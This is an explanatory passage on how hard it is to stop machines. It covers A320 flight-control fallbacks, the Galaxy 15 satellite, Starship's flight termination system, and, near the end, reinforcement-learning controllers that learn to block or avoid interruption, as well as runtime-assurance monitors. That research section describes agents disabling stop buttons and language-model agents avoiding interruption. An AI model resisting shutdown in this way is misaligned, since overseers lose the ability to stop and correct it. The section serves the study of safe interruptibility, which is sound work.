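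The crew did not know this when they slowed the aircraft at low altitude to check the stall protection. As the real angle of attack rose, the two frozen readings stayed low, so the protection never activated. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* explains that the third sensor was still working and the stall warning sounded. The pilots responded in the prescribed way, but the flight controls then changed to direct law, which has no automatic trim, and left the stabilizer in a nose-up position. Nobody touched the trim wheel, despite a message to trim by hand. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the aircraft stalled and fell into the Mediterranean, killing all seven people aboard.

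The same sensor fault had kept the protection from working when it was needed at Perpignan, where the sensors had frozen at an angle too low for the slow flight that followed. On flight 1829, over Spain, they had frozen at an angle too high for the faster flight that followed, so the protection acted when nothing was wrong. The 2014 procedure would not have helped the XL Airways crew at Perpignan, who had no reason to suspect the protection until they needed it.

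### AirAsia 8501 and the rudder limiter

On 28 December 2014, Indonesia AirAsia flight 8501 was cruising at 32,000 feet from Surabaya to Singapore. Its original fault was a minor one in the rudder travel limiter, which restricts how far the rudder can turn at high speed so that a large movement does not overload the tail. When both channels of the limiter fail, the limit stays at its last value, the autopilot and flight control protections keep working, and the flight can continue safely.

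The limiter's two channels each had cracked solder joints, which KNKT attributes to repeated heating and cooling. The cracks made the connection intermittent, so the fault came and went. The airline's maintenance summary for 2014 lists 23 reports of limiter trouble on this aircraft. On 19 December, the flight recorder registered 22 faults in two flights. Engineers usually cleared the fault by resetting the FACs and running a test, which the aircraft passed.

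On flight 8501, the failure of both channels set off a warning four times, at 23:01:10, 23:09:32, 23:13:41 and 23:15:36 UTC. The intervals shortened from about 8 minutes to 4 and then 2. After each of the first three warnings, the crew followed the displayed instruction to switch FAC 1 off and on with its push button, then do the same with FAC 2, and the limiter recovered.

After the fourth warning, unlike after the first three, the recorder shows that FAC 1 lost electrical power. It lost power at 23:16:28 and regained it 11 seconds later. FAC 2 lost power at 23:16:44 and regained it after 10 seconds.

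### The evidence for the circuit breakers

KNKT infers from the flight data that someone pulled the circuit breakers, as no recording shows it directly. When a FAC loses power, the recorder writes alternating minimum and maximum values for the parts that the FAC controls. The same pattern appears in the data for 25 December, when an engineer reset the FACs' breakers on the ground. A breaker can also pop out by itself after a short circuit, but somebody has to push it back in. Since power to both FACs came back, KNKT concludes that someone probably reset the breakers.

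The captain had been in the cockpit on 25 December when the limiter failed before departure and the engineer reset the breakers. He asked whether he could do the same if the problem returned, and the engineer said he could reset whenever the instruction appeared on the display. The display never shows an instruction to pull these breakers. KNKT thinks this experience may have led the captain to try pulling them in flight, but does not establish who pulled them.

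Airbus's handbook was unclear about whether pilots could pull the FACs' breakers in flight. It told them to restrict in-flight resets to a list of computers, which did not include the FACs' breakers. But it also told them to "consider and fully understand the consequences" before acting on other computers. According to KNKT, a pilot who believed he understood the consequences could take this as permission. No Airbus document described the effects of pulling the FACs' breakers in flight.

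The handbook was clearer that pilots must not reset more than one computer at a time unless instructed to. Whoever acted on flight 8501 may have believed he was obeying this rule. The general instructions for a reset were to pull the breaker, wait five seconds, push it in and wait three more. FAC 1 had its power back five seconds before FAC 2 lost its own, so by those steps the reset of FAC 1 was almost complete. But a FAC does not resume work after regaining power until a pilot switches its push button off and on. Nobody did this, so neither FAC was working when FAC 2 lost power.

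The order in which the breakers were pulled also mattered. Each FAC has one breaker for its 26-volt alternating supply and one for its 28-volt direct supply. Airbus told the investigators that pulling the direct supply first shuts the FAC down at once, but if the alternating supply is cut first, the FAC can still move the rudder by about two degrees before it shuts down. The recorder shows a two-degree deflection to the left, so the alternating supply was probably cut first. The autopilot had compensated for a smaller deflection when FAC 1 lost power. When FAC 2 also lost power, the autopilot disconnected and the rudder stayed where it was. As with MCAS, the effect of the controller's last command remained after the controller was switched off.

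### From alternate law to the stall

The loss of both FACs also changed the flight controls to alternate law. The deflected rudder rolled the aircraft left at about 6 degrees a second, and for nine seconds neither pilot moved his stick:

6 × 9 = 54 degrees,

which matches the bank angle on the recorder. Had either pilot responded within two seconds, the bank would have been about 12 degrees, no more than in a gentle turn. KNKT could not determine what the first officer, who was officially flying, was looking at. He had been flying through the autopilot until then, and warnings were sounding as the messages changed.

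When the first officer did react, he pulled the stick back and to the right. The aircraft rolled almost level within two seconds. He then moved the stick fully left, perhaps disoriented by the rapid roll, and the aircraft banked to 53 degrees again. He kept pulling back, and the aircraft climbed at up to 11,000 feet a minute and lost speed. A brief stall warning stopped when he eased the stick forward, so the aircraft was still responding normally. The stall warning returned at 23:17:23, 39 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and continued until the end of the recording.

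In normal law, the computers would have limited pitch to 30 degrees and bank to 67 degrees, and prevented a stall. Flight 8501 reached 45 degrees of pitch, 104 degrees of bank and an altitude of 38,500 feet. It then fell at about 12,000 feet a minute with its wings roughly level, and hit the sea less than four minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The captain repeatedly called out "pull down", which could mean moving the stick either back or forward, and the first officer mostly kept pulling back. The two sidesticks are not mechanically connected, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. The computers add the two signals, and at one point during the fall the captain was pushing forward by 15 degrees while the first officer was pulling back by 16, so the inputs almost cancelled out. The aircraft has a spoken "dual input" warning, but the stall warning suppressed it.

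The captain could have switched off the first officer's sidestick. Each sidestick has a button that disables the other stick while a pilot holds the button down. If the pilot holds it for more than 40 seconds, the other stick stays disabled after the button is released. The recorder shows the captain's button pressed twice, for two seconds and for five.

Neither pilot had practised recovering an A320 from extreme attitudes. The airline's training manual included such a course, but the airline did not give it to A320 pilots because Airbus's training manual stated that the flight control protections made it unnecessary. That reasoning applies only while the aircraft is in normal law. The pilots had practised responding to an approaching stall, but usually with the nose high. Here the nose was nearly level while the angle of attack was about 40 degrees, and the cockpit had no display of that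 angle.

### The same fallback in two flights

Alternate law ended the danger on one flight and began it on the other.

| | Lufthansa 1829 | AirAsia 8501 |
|---|---|---|
| Original fault | Two frozen angle-of-attack sensors | Cracked solder in the rudder limiter |
| Danger from the original fault | Stall protection forced the aircraft into a dive | None, apart from distraction |
| How the aircraft entered alternate law | Crew switched off ADR 2 on advice from the ground | Both FACs lost power, probably at the circuit breakers |
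| State of the aircraft at that moment | Level, with a pilot's hand on the stick | Level, on autopilot, with the rudder about to deflect |
| Time to act | 54 minutes after regaining level flight | 39 seconds before the lasting stall warning |
| Procedure for the original fault | None until December 2014 | Reset by push button, which worked only briefly |

The Lufthansa crew did not know the cause of their problem for most of an hour, but they knew what alternate law was and expected it. When they asked the technicians whether they could reset both FACs at the same time in flight, the technicians said that they could, and that the aircraft would then be in alternate law. The AirAsia crew lost both FACs within 16 seconds, and nothing in their reaction suggests that they expected the autopilot to disconnect.

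The AirAsia crew also had plenty of time before the power was cut. The failed limiter required only the displayed action, and they could have flown on to Singapore with the fault. But they had no approved way to stop a warning that kept returning. KNKT's investigators found in a simulator that the emergency cancel button silenced it, but the manual reserved that button for false warnings, and this one was real.

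KNKT lists the crew's handling of the aircraft in alternate law as a contributing factor, along with the cracked solder, the airline's maintenance and the electrical interruption. Lufthansa 1829 supports that emphasis, because it flew for 50 minutes in alternate law without difficulty. But its crew regained the autopilot almost at once and did not have to deal with a deflected rudder. Alternate law is a safe fallback mode only if somebody is flying the aircraft, and the pilots of flight 8501 had to take over from the automatic controls when the aircraft had just started to roll and they were dealing with something else.

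### The 2025 recall of the elevator computers

On 30 October 2025, an A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark pitched down by itself at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, according to the US investigators' preliminary report, reproduced in NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. According to BEA's notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably occurred while control was passing from one ELAC to the other.

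The airline's report to the US regulator, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, identified ELAC 2 as the cause of the incident. Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Its alert to operators limited the problem to one type of ELAC running software version L104. In the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could be violent enough to damage the aircraft's structure. According to EASA, a software update had introduced the weakness.

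On 28 November, EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify every affected ELAC before the aircraft's next flight, allowing only short flights without passengers to reach a workshop. Reuters's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025) cites industry sources as saying that about 6,000 aircraft were involved, over half the A320-family fleet. For newer aircraft, ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* describes the work as essentially undoing a recent software update, which took a few hours at most. Older aircraft needed new hardware. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of 2,007 US aircraft might need the change, at three hours of labour each.

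A pilot could not have prevented the JetBlue injuries by switching off the faulty computer, because the movement was over within five seconds. On flight 8501, nine seconds passed before anyone touched a stick. The JetBlue autopilot reacted faster than that, and it helped that nobody had disconnected it. The effective way to handle a weakness of this kind was to deactivate the software on the ground, across the whole fleet.

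Investigators have not yet established that radiation caused the JetBlue event. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, still describes the ELAC malfunction as a "possible contributing factor". Injured passengers have sued JetBlue and Airbus. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports their argument that the French investigators pointed to the switchover between ELACs and did not name radiation. The two explanations are compatible, since radiation could have corrupted data in one ELAC and made control pass to the other. The July directive keeps the ban on the affected computers but lets airlines install newer approved versions instead of the old one.

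## Galaxy 15 and Starship: stopping a machine out of reach

Airlines could send their A320s to a workshop to have the faulty software replaced, but nobody could reach Galaxy 15 or Starship when they failed. Galaxy 15, a communications satellite 36,000 kilometres above the equator, stopped responding to commands in April 2010, and its transmitters stayed on for more than eight months. SpaceX's Starship rocket lost its steering 85 seconds into its first flight in April 2023. Its self-destruct charges fired on command, but the vehicle held together for about another 40 seconds.

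### Why Galaxy 15 kept transmitting

The satellite company Intelsat used Galaxy 15 to relay television to North America from a fixed position, or slot, at 133 degrees west. The Christian Science Monitor's *Satellite goes rogue, threatens other spacecraft* calls it a "bent-pipe" design, which receives signals from the ground, amplifies them and sends them back down to customers' antennas.

Galaxy 15 stopped accepting commands on 5 April 2010, but almost everything else on board still worked. Without instructions from the ground, an automatic attitude controller kept the satellite facing the Earth and its solar panels facing the sun, so the batteries stayed charged and the transmitters had power. *AMOS Galaxy 15 Satellite Observations and Analysis* (Hall, 2011) gives further evidence from telescope measurements that the satellite was holding its orientation. Its brightness rose and fell in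 the same pattern on four consecutive nights, which would not happen if it were tumbling.

Galaxy 15 did need ground commands for two tasks, holding its orbital slot and slowing its reaction wheels, which the attitude controller spins to turn the satellite. Without commands to hold its slot, it drifted east. The Space Review's *Dealing with Galaxy 15* (2010) compares this drift to a car rolling into a valley, because the Earth's uneven gravity pulls stray satellites over the Americas towards 105 degrees west.

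Intelsat moved its television customers to a spare satellite, so Galaxy 15 soon had no broadcasts of its own to relay. But it could still pick up signals meant for other satellites on the same frequencies and rebroadcast them, which would interfere with reception on the ground.

### What Intelsat tried

In just under four weeks, Intelsat and the manufacturer, Orbital Sciences, sent between 150,000 and 200,000 commands, none of which had any effect.

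Repeating a command helps only if the attempts can fail independently. If each one had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through, the probability that all 150,000 would fail is

0.9999^150,000 ≈ 0.0000003.

But every command, including the order to turn off the transmitters, had to pass through the same locked-up command unit, so repeated attempts did not improve the chance of success. Galaxy 15 therefore had no independent stop path, unlike the reactor at Salem, whose trip system was separate from the controller that ran the plant.

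On 3 May, Intelsat tried to bypass the command unit by sending stronger signals for about 30 minutes, intended to make the satellite's power system malfunction and shut off the transmitters. This also failed, according to Space.com's *Attempt to Shut Down Zombie Satellite Galaxy 15 Fails*. Intelsat could not try again soon, because such strong signals might endanger other spacecraft and Galaxy 15 was approaching AMC-11, a satellite owned by its competitor SES.

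### How other operators avoided interference

Intelsat and SES expected Galaxy 15 to be within half a degree of AMC-11 from about 23 May to 7 June. SES planned to move another satellite, SES-1, into AMC-11's slot and switch traffic to whichever of the two was farther from Galaxy 15. The companies also used very large ground antennas, which can aim a signal at one satellite with little reaching its neighbours. For a later encounter, Spaceflight Now describes a 19-metre antenna in Clarksburg, Maryland, and an offer to duplicate customers' signals on other satellites.

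None of AMC-11's customers lost their signal, according to de Selding's *Runaway Zombie Satellite Galaxy 15 Continues to Pose Interference Threat*. Operators used variations of the plan for the rest of the year, 15 times in all. Space.com's *Software Glitch Blamed for Turning Satellite Into Space Zombie* reports that Galaxy 15 twice came within 0.4 degrees of another satellite. Two degrees of that orbit is about 1,470 kilometres, so the gap was

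0.4 ÷ 2 × 1,470 ≈ 290 kilometres.

Intelsat thought the episode had cost it perhaps less than $1 million. But Galaxy 15 drifted too far for its separate aviation navigation service to provide the expected coverage for air traffic in Alaska.

### How flat batteries restored control

Engineers expected Galaxy 15 to shut itself down eventually. Small outside forces keep twisting a satellite, and its reaction wheels absorb the twist by spinning faster. Without ground commands to slow them, the wheels would reach their maximum speed, or saturate. The satellite would then turn away from the sun and run down its batteries.

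The timing was hard to predict. Early estimates were for the summer of 2010, but the wheels gained momentum more slowly during the season when the satellite passes through the Earth's shadow. Intelsat later changed its forecast to between 28 November and 29 December.

The wheels saturated on 17 December, 256 days after the failure. The satellite lost its lock on the Earth, and the drop in power soon shut off the transmitters. But the command unit would restart only when the batteries were nearly flat. Hall explains that the wheels were probably saturated for only half of each 24-hour orbit. During the other half, the attitude controller could steady the satellite and partly recharge the batteries, which delayed the restart. The command unit reset on 23 December, and Galaxy 15 accepted commands again.

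US law already required satellites to have a way to stop transmitting. The US communications regulator's rule, FCC's *Cessation of emissions* (2009), lists "battery life, timing devices, ground command, etc." as suitable means. Ground command failed on Galaxy 15, but the transmissions ended when its battery ran down, so the satellite arguably complied. The rule sets no deadline, and its wording was the same in January 2025, according to FindLaw's *Cessation of emissions* (2025).

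### The investigation and the 21-day timer

In January 2011, Intelsat announced that an electrostatic discharge, a spark from built-up static electricity, had disrupted the satellite's software. Investigators ruled out a hardware fault because the restart had fixed the problem. Clark (2011), in *Build-up of static electricity turned satellite into zombie*, reports that investigators had narrowed the cause to two possibilities, both involving the effect of static on software, but were still trying to find out where the charge had built up.

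Intelsat also ruled out solar activity, which many in the industry had suspected. Denig (2010), in a presentation on that day's space weather, agrees that solar activity was unremarkable. But he found that a large disturbance in the Earth's magnetic field began 48 minutes before the failure and sharply increased the number of particles that can charge a satellite. That fits a static discharge well, though the timing alone does not prove that the disturbance caused the failure.

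Orbital and Intelsat wrote software patches for Galaxy 15 and similar satellites. One change was meant to keep the satellite responding to commands after another discharge. Another turns off the communications payload, the equipment that relays signals, if the satellite has received no suitable command for 21 days. With this timer in 2010, Galaxy 15 would have shut off its payload on 26 April, 27 days before it was due to come within half a degree of AMC-11.

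The timer got a real test in 2022, when Intelsat lost control of Galaxy 15 on 10 August, regained it on the 14th and lost it again the next day. Via Satellite's *Intelsat Loses Command of Galaxy 15 Satellite* (2022) quotes the company as saying that space weather had probably locked up both of the satellite's baseband units, which handle its commands. This was a common-cause failure, so having two units did not help. In a filing quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Intelsat loses control of broadcast satellite after geomagnetic storm* (2022), Intelsat told the FCC that the payload would turn itself off if no command arrived by 31 August.

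It did so on that date, 21 days after the first loss of control. SpaceNews (2022) reports that the satellite was about to pass through other satellites' slots. The timer worked because it needs no message to get through. It acts when something is missing, like a fail-safe brake that engages when the power fails. The timer did not stop the drift, so operators still had to prevent other satellites from colliding with Galaxy 15.

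A shorter timer would silence a stray satellite sooner but give the operator less time to move customers elsewhere. In 2010, Galaxy 15 was still carrying customers' broadcasts while its replacement was on the way.

### How a rocket destroys itself

When a rocket goes off course over a populated area, there is no time to wait for its batteries to run down. Large rockets therefore carry a flight termination system, which uses explosives to break open the tanks. The usual aim is to let the fuel and oxidizer mix and burn immediately, so that the rocket doesn't reach the ground largely intact.

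For decades, a safety officer on the ground watched each flight and could send a destruct command by radio. An autonomous flight termination system makes that decision on board the rocket. It typically has its own position sensors, batteries and computers, so that a failure in the rocket's guidance does not disable it. Before launch, engineers load it with rules, such as a boundary that the rocket must not cross. If the rocket breaks a rule, the system fires the destruct charges without a command from the ground.

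The main advantage of an autonomous system is speed. A NASA manager quoted by O'Callaghan in *Aerospace America* says a person typically takes three to five seconds to decide, while an autonomous system takes milliseconds. A rocket moving at 1 kilometre a second travels 3 to 5 kilometres while a person decides. The on-board system also keeps working when the rocket is over the horizon, out of reach of ground antennas.

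SpaceX first flew such a system from Cape Canaveral in 2017, on a Falcon 9. Wayne Monteith, the Air Force commander who oversaw the launch, had studied the data and was confident the system would work, but he told O'Callaghan that it was "very tense".

### Starship's 40 seconds

Starship took off from Boca Chica, Texas, on 20 April 2023 with 30 of its 33 booster engines running. According to SpaceX chief executive Elon Musk, whose account Foust summarizes in *Starship after the dust settles*, more engines failed on the way up, and the rocket lost its steering 85 seconds into the flight.

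The destruct command came nearly two minutes later. According to SpaceX's statement, which Tesla Oracle reproduces, the vehicle broke up 237 seconds after engine ignition. Musk estimated that the break-up came 40 seconds after the command, which would put the command at about 197 seconds. By then the vehicle had left its planned path, lost altitude and begun to tumble. Losing steering does not necessarily endanger anyone, and a system that enforces flight limits need not act until the vehicle breaks one.

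All the detonators fired as expected, according to SpaceX, but the tanks did not rupture quickly enough. MyRGV (2023) reports that Musk called the delay "way too long" and said the system needed more detonation cord, an explosive line that cuts the tanks open, particularly at high altitude. He thought the denser air lower down had probably helped to tear the vehicle apart. Charlie Garcia, an engineer at another space company, studied the video frame by frame and noticed gas venting just after three minutes, which he thinks may have been the charges going off without destroying the vehicle. SpaceX had not published a detailed account of the failure when O'Callaghan wrote, so it is uncertain how much the charges contributed to the eventual break-up.

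The delay was about ten times as long as a human safety officer would have taken to decide. A vehicle travelling at 500 metres a second, for example, covers 20 kilometres in 40 seconds. Starship was over the Gulf of Mexico, and its debris fell into the sea. Donald Edberg, a professor of launch vehicle design, told O'Callaghan that it could have killed people if it had gone in another direction.

More sensors or computers would not have helped, because the decision was correct and the signal reached the detonators. Only testing the charges on a realistic tank in realistic conditions could have shown that they were too weak.

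The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, required SpaceX to investigate. The FAA's letter closing the investigation lists 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the termination system (FAA, 2023). The licence had covered only one launch. Before flying again, SpaceX had to carry out every action that affected public safety and obtain a modified licence. Musk had expected requalifying the termination system to take longer than anything else, according to Space.com's *SpaceX should be ready to launch Starship again*. SpaceX strengthened and requalified the system, and the FAA approved a second flight in November 2023.

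On that flight, the upper stage's six engines shut down on command and the termination system then destroyed the stage, according to MyRGV's report on the FAA's findings. A rocket keeps moving after its engines shut down, on a path set by its speed and direction.

### The cost of a last resort

A factory loses some production time when a false alarm stops a robot, but a false alarm that triggers a rocket's termination system destroys the vehicle and its cargo. If a termination system wrongly fired once in 1,000 flights, and each rocket and its cargo were together worth $200 million, false alarms would cost an average of $200,000 per flight.

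Ground staff stopped receiving data from Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket four minutes after its launch from New Zealand in 2017, and a safety officer ended the flight at an altitude of 224 kilometres. The company later traced the loss of data to a programming error in ground equipment. The officer's decision was still reasonable, because without data nobody could tell whether the rocket was on course. An on-board termination system would not have needed the ground link, though its sensors or rules could also be wrong.

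Destroying a rocket also drops debris on whatever lies below. In February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B veered off course just after lift-off and crashed near a village. It carried a termination system, but Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, told O'Callaghan that China chose not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. The Chinese government reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest hundreds.

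Explosives would have been a poor way to stop Galaxy 15. The Space Review counts 1,238 known objects in and around the geostationary belt, where there is no air to slow debris and bring it down. Blowing up the satellite would have ended its transmissions at once but left many fragments among the satellites Intelsat was trying to protect.

### What "always" can mean

The claim that a narrow system can always be switched off can mean that switching it off is physically possible, that it can be done in time to prevent the harm, or that it can be done without unacceptable losses.

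| Case | Physically possible? | In time? | At an acceptable cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy 15, 2010 | Yes, once power ran low | No, it passed other satellites for months | Yes, perhaps under $1 million |
| Galaxy 15 payload, 2022 | Yes, by timer | Yes, before it reached other slots | Yes, customers had moved to another satellite |
| Starship, 2023 | Yes, by explosives | Yes, but only because it was over the sea | Yes, for a test flight with nobody on board |
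| Long March 3B, 1996 | Yes, by explosives | Apparently | No, in the operators' judgement |

Deactivation was physically possible in every case. This is a weak claim, because any machine that runs on stored or collected energy stops when the energy runs out, even if its controls have failed. By that standard, Galaxy 15 could be deactivated in 2010, even though its owner had no working way to turn it off.

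How quickly a shutdown must work depends on the machine and its surroundings. Galaxy 15 took about seven weeks to come near another satellite, so a 21-day timer is fast enough. A rocket near a town may need to be stopped within seconds, so a termination system that takes 40 seconds to break it up is too slow.

Designers can often make a stop faster if they accept other drawbacks, as with a shorter timer or a larger explosive charge. For a rocket, they have to make that choice before launch, because they can't improve the termination system during a flight that lasts minutes. Intelsat could improve its satellite in orbit, but it couldn't install the 21-day timer on Galaxy 15 until the satellite accepted commands again.

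## Learning controllers that are interrupted or replaced by a backup

Galaxy 15 and Starship were hard to stop because parts of their stop paths failed, not because their controllers had adapted to people's attempts to stop them. A controller that learns from experience may adapt if being stopped reduces its reward. It may learn to avoid the places where people stop it, or to block the stop itself. This requires neither general intelligence nor a wish to survive. In a 2017 experiment, a small program that could only move up, down, left and right on a grid learned to disable the mechanism that interrupted it.

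### How a program learns to avoid a stop

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a reward, a number that scores the results. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that have brought the most reward in total.

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes how a robot can learn to block access to its stop button. The robot occasionally makes a random move to test whether it increases its reward. If one such move happens to block the way to the button, nobody can interrupt that run, so it lasts longer and earns more reward, and the robot becomes more likely to repeat the move. Hiding the button from the robot's sensors would not prevent this, because the robot can learn to lock a door just from earning more reward in runs where the door is locked, without detecting that a button exists.

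A robot can also learn to avoid being stopped without disabling anything. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or, for a larger reward, fetch boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These shutdowns give the robot more incentive to stay indoors, which changes the task it is learning even though its designers set the rewards correctly.

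Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it eventually behaves as though nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have done so. To make this possible, they treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the robot's actions with those set by a fixed rule, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff. The learning program records these as actions the robot took.

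### Why Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa does not

Two standard learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep an estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each situation. After every action, the program moves the estimate part of the way towards a target. The methods differ only in the target:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × the highest estimate among the next actions
- Sarsa: reward + γ × the estimate for the action that actually came next

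The factor γ is less than 1, so later rewards count for less. Q-learning estimates how well the program could do if it chose the best action from then on. Sarsa instead evaluates the behaviour that occurred, including any action that an interruption forced.

Suppose a robot has two routes to its goal. The short one is worth 44 points but leads through a corridor where people stop the robot half the time, and an interrupted run scores zero. A detour is worth 38. Leaving out γ, Sarsa values the short route at

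0.5 × 44 + 0.5 × 0 = 22,

so the robot takes the detour. Q-learning has separate estimates for going on and for standing still in the corridor. An interruption forces the robot to stand still, so the zero counts against standing still, and the estimate for going on remains 44. Q-learning uses the higher of the two, and the robot keeps to the short route.

With Sarsa, the robot would switch to the detour once people stopped it on more than 6 ÷ 44 ≈ 14% of its runs. The calculation is the same whether the detour only avoids the corridor or leads past a switch that disables the stop. The Q-learning robot, which ignores interruptions, averages 22 points a run, 16 fewer than it would earn on the detour. Its owners accept that loss to keep a robot they can stop.

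Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and a slightly modified Sarsa, which they call Safe Sarsa, are safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Safe Sarsa calculates the target with an action drawn from the program's own rule for choosing actions, instead of the action forced by the interruption.

### The gridworld test

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested two then-recent learning programs. A simulated robot had to cross a small warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points, and lost a point for every step. The direct route crossed a tile that had a 50% chance of freezing the robot for the rest of the run, which lasted at most 100 steps. A button off the direct route disabled the freezing.

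The direct route takes 8 steps and the route over the button 12, according to Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, who reused the grid. They are therefore worth 42 and 38 points. But a frozen robot keeps losing a point per step, so an interrupted run scores about −100, and the direct route is worth on average

0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29.

Pressing the button is worth 67 points a run to a learner that takes interruptions into account. A2C, which like Sarsa learns from the behaviour that occurred, learned to press it. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, was indifferent to the interruptions, as the theory predicted.

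Rainbow's result depended on the program recording the move the robot actually made whenever the interruption overrode the proposed move. Leike and colleagues had to change their software to do this. If the program had recorded the proposed move instead, the poor result would have lowered Rainbow's estimate of the value of going on, just as it does with Sarsa. A recording error can therefore remove the protection that the theorem provides.

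Both programs were small neural networks trained for a million steps. The test isolated one mechanism in a world with four possible moves, and it is now mainly of historical interest. Language models have also avoided interruption in this grid, as Gallego found. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, warn that even apparent acceptance of interruption can come from a misunderstanding.

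### Learning from emergency stops

Robot trainers often want a learner to take interruptions into account, because a stop indicates that it was doing something wrong. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) studied a learner whose only feedback was losing a point for each emergency stop. In one test, a simulated spacecraft was supposed to land, and a supervisor program stopped it if it descended too fast near the ground. The learner avoided the stops by staying away from the ground.

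A craft that never approaches the ground never triggers a stop, so the stops did not rule out staying away from it. Pronovost and colleagues show that the outcome depends on how much information the stops provide. If a supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best behaviour avoids all stops, but many useless behaviours also avoid them if the supervisor stops only one bad action in one situation.

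To fix this, they start from an earlier controller that already knows something of the task, and penalize the learner both for being stopped and for departing from that controller. The spacecraft landed with this method. But the result depends on the earlier controller. Further training barely improved one that had itself learned only from stops and already succeeded nearly half the time.

The lander's behaviour is easy to mistake for a good safety record because its controller has few emergency stops, even though it never does its job. The number of emergency stops is informative only alongside a measure of whether the machine completes its task.

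### Limits of the theorem

The simplest protection is to finish training before people begin to interrupt the controller. In one of Riedl and Harrison's simulations, a robot that had learned its task without interruptions earned 9,967 points a run. When interruptions began after training, its score fell to 5,655, but it did not try to prevent them because it was no longer learning. Orseau and Armstrong's theorem is needed when a controller keeps learning while people interrupt it, and the theorem's conditions are hard to meet.

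The robot has to try every action in every situation infinitely many times. If people always stopped it in a certain situation, it would never find out what else it could do there. In the proof, the robot is therefore allowed to ignore some stop commands, but less often over time. Under one permitted schedule, it ignores a command with probability 1 ÷ √n, where n is the number of times it has been in that situation. After 10,000 visits it would still ignore 1% of commands. Reaching 0.00001, the lowest probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, would take 10 billion visits.

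The robot chooses at random at each step whether to obey, so it soon obeys a stop command that stays on. A smaller constant in the formula also reduces the share of commands it ignores, but slows its exploration. Even so, no safety engineer would accept a stop path that ignores commands at random to let the robot explore. In practice, a designer would make the robot always obey and give up the guarantee for those situations.

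The theorem also assumes that the robot can get from any situation to any other, which is untrue of an aircraft that has crashed. Orseau and Armstrong extend their result to a much wider range of environments, but only for an idealized learner that no computer could run. They leave open whether every learning method can be made safely interruptible, including methods that directly adjust the rule for choosing actions. The guarantee holds only in the long run and does not limit how much a learner may avoid interruptions before then. According to Riedl and Harrison, engineers would have to find a suitable schedule by trial and error.

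Even if all its conditions hold, the theorem does not guarantee that stopping is safe. It applies to any interruption rule, so it covers a drone that cuts its motors in mid-air as well as one that lands. It also does not lead the learner to prepare for a stop. Another grid in the 2017 test shows why this can be a problem. A flask of whisky stood on the way to the goal, and drinking it made 90% of the robot's later moves random. Rainbow drank the whisky because it estimated how well it could do if it could still choose its moves. A version with Sarsa's target learned to walk around the flask. A controller that ignores interruptions may likewise bring a machine into a position where an interruption is dangerous.

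*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several learners at once. It says that installing a kill switch is not a technical challenge, and that the real challenge is training a learner not to avoid it. Installing the switch may be easy in a simulation, where the programmer can halt everything, but the breakers that failed at Salem and the command unit that failed on Galaxy 15 are reasons to doubt that it is easy on physical machines.

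### Giving control to a backup

Another approach, runtime assurance, does not depend on what the controller has learned. The learned controller runs the plant while a separate monitor watches the plant's state. If the plant is about to leave a set of safe conditions, the monitor switches control to a backup controller. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) calls this switching design simplex, and notes that the backup is usually less efficient than the learned controller.

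Engineers may be able to prove that a simple monitor and a simple backup keep the plant safe whatever the learned controller does, provided that the switch to the backup happens in time. They then don't have to verify the learned controller itself. A design whose monitor is also a neural network loses much of this advantage.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) recommends keeping the monitor completely independent of the main controller, much as a reactor's trip system is kept separate from its control system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises developers of AI agents to build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's own reasoning.

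Keeping the monitor and switch independent of the controller also limits the harm if the controller learns to avoid takeovers. A controller that cannot affect the monitor, its sensors or the switch can prevent a takeover only by keeping the plant within the safe conditions. At worst it becomes useless, like the spacecraft that stayed off the ground. The protection weakens if the controller can influence what the monitor measures.

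Designers also have to decide whether to use the backup during training. A controller that loses reward at each takeover has an incentive to stay away from the safety limits, while one trained without that penalty may keep reaching them. In 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* described the best way to include the backup in training as an open research question.

### When the backup takes over too late

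Automatic ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft works on the same principle, with a human pilot as the main controller. A computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up now and compares that path with a terrain map. The computer takes over only when the recovery path comes too close to the ground, for example because the pilot has fainted or become disoriented. It then levels the wings and pulls up.

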